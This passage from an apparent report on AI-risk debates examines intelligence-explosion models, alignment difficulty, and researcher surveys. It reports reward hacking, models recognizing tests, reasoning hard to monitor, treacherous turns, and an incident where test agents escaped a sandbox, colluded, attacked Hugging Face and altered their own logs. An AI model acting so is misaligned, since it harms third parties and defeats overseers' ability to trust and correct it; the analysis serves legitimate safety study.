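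The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the economists think it is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the product is below 0.3. The product could also be too low if r is wrong. With the estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the product rises to about 1.2, which is enough for acceleration.

The Epoch index gives some reason to doubt that estimate. Its rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Training computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year, which leaves a factor of 2 to 2.5 for better algorithms and implies an r of 0.6 to 0.8. The economists' conclusion therefore looks right for the period they studied. But it rests on an average over more than a year, while AI was becoming more useful to researchers, and they believe that g is rising too. Two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham,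 call the calibration "very loose" in the METR note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. Below 1, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but progress can still be very fast because companies keep adding people and chips. METR's steep graph is therefore not evidence that an explosion has begun. The number can also pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, so the absence of a visible acceleration is not evidence that an explosion is far off.

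In September 2026, Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, noting that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents reliably complete has grown slowly. The agents still fail most several-hour tasks. A researcher can benefit from such an agent if its failures are easy to spot, but someone has to spend time checking for them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects this kind of friction to persist. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, more of their work is repeated or wasted. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he still expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In terms of the model, he predicts that effective research effort will grow more slowly than A. This is plausible for agents that share the same habits and blind spots, but nobody has measured how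 much effort is lost.

### The warning of September 28

On September 28, 2026, 22 researchers published a paper asking governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Their summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The summary says preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

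The signatories do not claim that an intelligence explosion will happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account that draws on Axios, reports that they say hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. Much of their evidence on automation comes from the companies themselves, including Anthropic's 26% figure. Two of the signatories, Pachocki and Clark, see more of the unpublished data than almost anyone, but their signatures do not make those figures independent.

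The paper is compatible with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, economists who measured a loop in which people still do much of the work. Its 22 authors consider what happens once AI does nearly all of it. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reports that they think AI could, within two years, mostly automate research projects that take people months.

How much AI speeds up research will depend heavily on the last few tasks that people still have to do. Choosing good experiments, for example, takes the kind of judgment that models lacked in METR's November tests. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, AI could speed up research at most tenfold. The 1,000-fold speedup in *AI 2027* would require people to do less than a thousandth of the work. But even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

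## Does alignment get harder as AI systems become more capable?

A tenfold speedup in AI research would be less alarming if research on controlling AI sped up just as much. Concerned researchers doubt that even this would be enough, because they think each gain in capability makes alignment harder. This is not obviously true, since many early chatbots failed because they misread requests or made up facts, and better models do this less often. But these researchers worry about systems that understand what their developers want and do something else, and greater capability could help such systems hide what they are doing.

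### Work that people cannot check

Developers shape a model's behavior by rewarding answers that a person or program judges to be good. An accountant can tell whether an AI has filled in a tax return correctly. If the same AI designs a power grid, the accountant can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing, so training on those ratings would teach the AI to sound convincing.

If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are seriously flawed, graders who catch 90% of the flaws will mistakenly reward 10 bad answers, while graders who catch half will reward 50. Weak grading may also distort what the model learns, because an answer that leaves out uncertainty can score better than one that includes it.

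Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of what developers will do once models become smarter than people, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Nobody has a superhuman system to practice on, so researchers use a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor to train a stronger one. They then measure how close the stronger model comes to the performance it would have reached with a better teacher. Anthropic found that AI agents working on this problem outperformed human researchers. The result is encouraging, but a superintelligence may have much less in common with its human supervisors than two language models trained on similar text have with each other.

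Checking work is often easier than doing it, which helps people supervise AI systems. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she could never have found. But this advantage is largest in fields where work is quick to verify, as is the ability to correct errors in long answers.

### Stronger systems find more loopholes

A grader can also be wrong about what counts as success. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term specification gaming for cases where a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates their intention. Researchers who train language models usually call this reward hacking. In a well-known example from a decade ago, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game earned points by hitting targets along the course, so it circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

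Better search makes such loopholes easier to find. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 gets the maximum score without doing the task. A system that tries 100 strategies will find it about 1% of the time, and one that tries 10,000 will find it 63% of the time. Training then rewards the strategy, which makes the system more likely to look for similar loopholes elsewhere.

Reward hacks at OpenAI have become more complex as its models have become more capable, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), though most are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package found a previously unknown flaw in its test setup, copied the original package and submitted it for a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need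 solve. Fine." OpenAI found that training reinforced complex cheating of this kind, which became more common as a training run went on.

Developers can close loopholes as they find them, and more capable models can help them search. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Developers also control the whole test and can rerun it. However, they have to find the loopholes that matter before training rewards a system for exploiting them, and a system that searches more widely than its graders will find some first.

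### Tests that models recognize

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone designing it to. If training rewards good behavior in tests, and the model can distinguish tests from real use, it may learn to behave well only in tests.

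In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. A model that misbehaved in 10% of the situations it took to be real, but never in those it recognized as tests, would misbehave less often in testing as it recognized more of the tests.

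| Share of tests the model recognizes | Misbehavior in tests | Misbehavior in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

On these assumptions, the level of test recognition that OpenAI and Apollo Research found would make tests only slightly misleading. The trend is more worrying, since a model that recognized nearly every test would look twenty times safer than it was. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by copying situations from real use, but this gets harder as models get better at noticing small differences. However, a model that often mistakes real work for a test might also behave better at work.

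### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text to catch a model that is recognizing tests or planning to cheat. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra much harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

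OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade monitoring when instructed to do so in adversarial tests. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that this ability is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore appears to be better behaved, but this is somewhat less certain because it also appears to be harder to monitor.

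Some of the difficulty comes from how companies choose to build their models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the model's reported use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. If companies agreed to keep reasoning readable, more capable models need not be so much harder to monitor, but a company that refused might gain a cheaper or faster model.

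### Failures that allow no second attempt

Commercial flying became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe in the same way, by finding faults and correcting them. Grey and Segerie object that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe.

Whether people can recover from a failure matters even when each failure is unlikely. Suppose developers build 50 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing badly. They should expect one failure at most, and if they can recover from it, they can learn from it. If any failure would be permanent, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

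Developers will still see smaller failures first, and may learn enough from them to prevent larger ones. A system that tried to take control but lacked the ability would give them a useful warning. But a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn, and developers would then get no such warning. To do this, a system would need a lasting goal, an understanding of its situation and enough self-control to wait through months of testing. Nobody has shown that a deployed system has all of these, but developers who rely on tests and readable reasoning would find it harder to notice one that did.

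### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

AI systems already help train their successors, so a flaw in one model could affect the next. Suppose each generation has probability p of keeping the goals its developers intended. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that all n generations keep those goals is pⁿ.

| Chance for each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
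|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

An alignment method that works 95% of the time for each generation of AI systems would have a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten generations. An intelligence explosion could produce ten generations within a few years, leaving little time to examine each one.

This calculation has the same form as LeCun's argument that errors compound in long answers, and it also leaves out correction. AI systems can correct their mistakes, and developers may also be able to correct a model's goals. If each generation has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of keeping the intended goals is 0.95 per generation and 0.60 over ten. If tests catch four out of five such errors before the model trains a successor, those chances rise to 0.99 and 0.90.

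Repairing flaws late also helps. Without repairs, the probability that the current model has the right goals falls with each generation. If developers have a 50% chance in each generation of fixing a flaw they missed earlier, that probability never falls below about 0.91, however many generations pass.

Assuming that errors are independent could make the estimated chance of keeping the goals too low or too high. If half of all development programs used a method that never fails, and the other half used one that works 90% of the time, the average would still be 0.95. But the chance of getting through ten generations would be 0.67 rather than 0.60, because the failures would be concentrated in the less reliable programs. Errors may also become more likely as models become more capable. If the chance of keeping the goals fell by one percentage point per generation, from 0.99 to 0.90, the chance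 of keeping them through all ten would be 0.57.

Fixing flaws also becomes less reliable if AI systems do the checking. A flawed model that helps write the tests for its successor could pass on the flaw and weaken the test that should catch it. A thousand copies of one model would probably miss the same errors, so they would give much less protection than a thousand independent inspectors.

No study has followed a flaw through ten generations of advanced models. The closest evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that within 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which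 had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The experiment covers only one step between models of roughly similar ability, so it cannot show whether p is 0.95 or 0.999, a difference that would determine how safe a long chain is.

### The strong version: Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky draws the much stronger conclusion that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

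Yudkowsky and Soares begin by describing AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but they do not write the billions of numbers that result, and they barely understand them. Training selects for behavior that scores well, and many different internal goals could produce the same behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having surviving children. This gave people desires that led to children in the ancestral environment, rather than a single-minded wish for children. For example, they developed a taste for sweet food, which supplied scarce energy. Modern people can satisfy such desires without serving the goal that shaped them, by using contraception or drinking artificially sweetened sodas with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to diverge from its training goal in the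 same way when its growing abilities give it options it never had in training.

The AI would not need to hate people to harm them. As in Russell's argument from instrumental goals, people use energy and materials that the AI could use, and they might interfere with its plans. Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers would have only one chance, because they would have to test their methods on systems too weak to take over and then rely on those methods for a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch.

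The analogy between evolution and AI training is useful but incomplete. Evolution could select only on the number of surviving offspring, over whole lifetimes, and nobody checked what the animals wanted. Developers can grade individual answers, read some of a model's reasoning, test it on unfamiliar cases and return to an earlier version if they dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that all of these methods still act on behavior, and that a capable enough system could behave well for the wrong reasons. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a well-behaved model must have the goals its developers intended, but it is weaker support for near-certain extinction. That conclusion also requires that the model's goals differ enough from the intended ones to be fatal, that developers fail to notice the difference and that nobody can stop the system afterwards.

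### Why alignment might be tractable

The opposing case starts with the training data. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral judgments, explanations of what people want and complaints about what they dislike. In 2019, Russell imagined a robot that disables a human to fetch coffee because nobody had told it that this was wrong. A current language model can explain why it is wrong. Training on human writing may also instill human values, because a model that learns to continue the writing of decent people learns to write as they do. But the same data includes fraud and cruelty, and a model can accurately describe what people value without acting on it.

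Developers also have finer control than the evolution analogy suggests. Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8 with a training set of just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic calculates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. If a small, well-chosen set of examples can change a large model's behavior that much, alignment may not require more resources as models grow.

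The third reason for optimism is that more capable models are better alignment researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced several safety failures, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with minimal human help. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. Claude read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on another model and used the results to improve the next attempt.

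Claude found ways to reduce all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. (A method that raised a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75% of the gap.) The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those it had practiced on. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers.

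The comparison with human researchers is less impressive than it looks because they could not revise their proposed methods after seeing results, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. The model in that run was Gemma-2-2B, which is tiny by current standards. Claude also relied mostly on known ideas, and 98% of its proposals on sycophancy used one published technique. Its work still has practical value because much of alignment research consists of trying known ideas carefully, which AI agents can do around the clock.

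A more serious limit is that Claude was optimizing scores on tests of alignment, which can have the same loopholes as other tests. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work, and it found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. It also notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that strengthened cheating at OpenAI.

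Automated alignment research therefore helps most with failures that people can already recognize and measure, but concerned researchers worry most about those that people can't. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. This finding complicates plans to hand alignment research over to large numbers of AI systems, and it soon became relevant outside the laboratory.

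### The Hugging Face incident

AI companies test how well their models can break into software to decide what safeguards the models need. In July 2026, OpenAI ran such a test, called ExploitGym, on several models, including a research model that it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some got online. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into its systems and obtaining a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI linked the attack to its test four days later.

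OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

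The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task and unethical. Over 90% of those already active on the message board joined anyway, typically because they thought it would help the group cheat. A few refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, though the cases investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When they tried to conceal something, they were almost always trying to hide it from the scorer.

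These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks answering such questions would require running the models in similar situations and searching their training data for earlier cases.

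### Misaligned agents or badly built sandboxes?

LeCun blames OpenAI's engineers for building leaky sandboxes, and several security experts agree with him. Origo's Hungarian account, *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), quotes the researcher Martin Boone as saying that the incident looked like human error and that a properly isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another security specialist, called the incident a huge failure of control.

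The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reports that Bengio called the incident a "wake-up call" and said that controlled tests had been showing such behavior for months. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that calling the agent reckless is a category error, because software has only the purposes that its developers' instructions, incentives and tests create. She thinks talk of what a model "wants" steers attention towards technical research and away from liability and mandatory testing.

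Marcus takes a position between them in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He notes that the system was only cheating on a test and did not invent its own goal or try to take over the world. But he expects more such incidents, because every guardrail so far could be bypassed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that companies can be responsible for their models' behavior without fully controlling it.

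OpenAI's findings give LeCun considerable support, because they show ordinary management failures that companies can fix. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products and without its monitors of written reasoning. It believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT can reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An internal team had noticed signs of the problem in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know about the agents' message board.

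LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is less convincing. OpenAI had asked them to break into particular programs set up for the test, not to attack another company, and the agents themselves noted that such an attack was probably unauthorized. An employee who robs a bank to meet a sales target has not followed instructions, even if the manager set an impossible target and left the bank's door open.

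The sandbox argument also partly supports the concerned researchers. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Less capable agents would have stayed inside. Cutting every connection to the internet, as Boone suggests, would work much better. Developers can do that during a test, but customers want agents that can send email, install software and manage company systems, and an isolated agent can't do that work.

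A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when companies run agents in large numbers. Suppose one agent in 100 would try to break out without safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. Among 20,000 agents, safeguards would cut the number that try from 200 to two. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

The incident is mixed evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. It shows that training can produce behavior the developers did not want, and that a model can understand an ethical objection and ignore it. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, which is close to what training had rewarded. They showed no sign of the strange, long-term goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have. The incident is stronger evidence for the simpler claim that more capable systems find more damaging loopholes.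 People who already expected AI to be dangerous tend to stress different parts of the incident than people who expected it to be safe.

### Fewer failures, but more serious ones

OpenAI rates the danger of its models' capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The rating measures Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI's alignment tests found that Astra breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A falling rate of misbehavior therefore does not by itself mean that the danger is falling.

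Suppose an older model breaks its restrictions in one task out of 1,000 and a newer one in one out of 2,000. If each violation by the newer model does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per task is five times as high. If companies also give it ten times as many tasks, the total is fifty times as high. To keep the total constant, alignment would have to improve enough to cut the older model's violation rate a hundredfold, to one task in 100,000.

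Developers may manage this. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from instructions and software it already had, and Anthropic's automated researchers made large improvements in days. But in both cases the companies knew how to measure the failures. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, describes the incident as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, and incidents at other companies suggest that more warnings will follow. Those warnings will help only while people can still detect the failures and switch the systems off.

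## What do surveys and structured debates show about why researchers disagree?

Bengio and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face attack, and each lesson fit what he already believed. To find out why such disagreements last, several research groups have polled thousands of AI researchers and, in one case, had 22 people debate for eight weeks. The results count against the common explanations that skeptics have never heard the case for concern and that they think powerful AI will never arrive.

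### How far apart researchers are

AI Impacts, which analyzed Etzioni's 2016 poll, also runs its own survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if eight people say 5% and two say 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%.

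The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and most of the rise in time horizons. The survey also asked when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected date has moved closer in every round.

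| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey. The mean rose much less, to 18.3%. The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are neighboring choices. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would not have moved if a few more of them had written 5% instead. It is more informative that 26% gave at least 25%, which means a large minority of published AI researchers think the risk is very high.

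Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, the share of all those contacted who would give at least 10% would be about 34%, compared with 51% of respondents. That is still about a third. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from.

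Some researchers are also optimistic and concerned at the same time. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That group made up about a third of all respondents.

Asking a chatbot for the figure gives a false impression of agreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, far narrower than the range of human answers. Surveys, experts or forecasts came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written rather than judging the risk independently.

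### How much depends on the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. His objection to the latter questions is fair, because somebody who thinks such machines are impossible can't answer them honestly. But the question behind the 5% median doesn't require that assumption, and a skeptic could answer zero.

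A more damaging problem is that the answers are inconsistent. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control advanced AI. The broad question already covers these outcomes, so the narrower probability cannot be higher. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broad question. Mentioning a specific cause seems to make the disaster easier to imagine.

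Predicted dates are just as sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when AI could automate every occupation gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. A researcher's "timeline" may therefore depend as much on how the question is worded as on what the researcher believes about AI.

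A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main one. This does not contradict AI Impacts' result, because many researchers take existential risk seriously when asked about it, even though few think of it first. Similarly, a homeowner asked about her biggest worry will probably mention the mortgage, even if she also thinks a fire is likely enough to insure against. The 2024 survey has a similar pattern. In it, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

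Survey answers also depend on how disaster is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if society carries on as usual. The examples of catastrophe include a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so these answers are weak evidence about extinction, even though they sound far more alarming than anything in AI Impacts' surveys.

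Some researchers refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60 to 80%, while others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate. When a survey requires a percentage, people with this last view have to give one anyway, and a respondent who writes 5% may only mean that the risk isn't zero.

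### Doubts about present methods

Polls give clearer support to the skeptics' doubt that current methods will produce AGI. In March 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research reported that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up present approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce it.

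Both polls predate the systems of 2026, but many researchers still have this doubt. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought present methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were. The sample is small and the questions differ from those in the earlier polls, so the lower figure does not prove that skepticism has declined.

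However, the same poll shows that people can think AGI needs a breakthrough without thinking it is distant. In it, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said a breakthrough is necessary, at least 18% must be in both groups. Most of them presumably expect somebody to make the breakthrough soon.

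### Tools or agents

Severin Field wanted to know which beliefs go together with concern about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average rating in each profession for six of the statements.

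| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
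| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who expect AI to remain a controllable tool also tend to think that risks are overstated, that humans can switch off a misbehaving system, and that AGI should come soon. People who expect AI to become an uncontrollable agent tend to think that it will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. LeCun and Russell disagreed along these lines in 2019.

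The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, knowing someone's rating of one statement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings of the other. Many people also hold beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have said both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but dislike the publicity around it.

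The 42% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a claim about timing with a claim about priorities. Somebody who thinks AGI is 40 years off but wants to start work now would disagree with it, and so would somebody who expects AGI next year.

### Does unfamiliarity cause skepticism?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, the figure was 58%. People who knew these ideas were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

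Field's sample is too small to support much of this. About 23% of his respondents, or some 26 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15% of that group is about four people. Several of the 26 were probably professional safety researchers, most of whom he recruited from the fellowship program where he was working. The safety researchers' nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. A few people who study these ideas for a living, and who chose the job because the risk worried them, could account for much of the difference.

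Even a large sample would not show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worried or being worried leads them to read more about AI safety. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also found that concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a skeptic could use the same reasoning to say that concern comes from not understanding how AI systems work.

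Field ran a small experiment that tested more directly whether reading the arguments changes people's minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, then asked for their ratings again. The ratings barely changed, and he could not detect a significant difference between the texts. If skeptics disagreed only because they hadn't seen the arguments, a clear statement of them should have had some effect. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, roughly 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a weak treatment. A proper test would need skeptics who spend weeks on the arguments.

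### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test in April and May 2023. In its forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) gave 0.38%. Readers complained that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the case for concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a study to find the source of their disagreement. A journal version appeared in December 2025.

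The institute recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), who had all put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Participants debated on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with somebody from the other group. On these calls they had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

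| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start: median | Start: range | End: median | End: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
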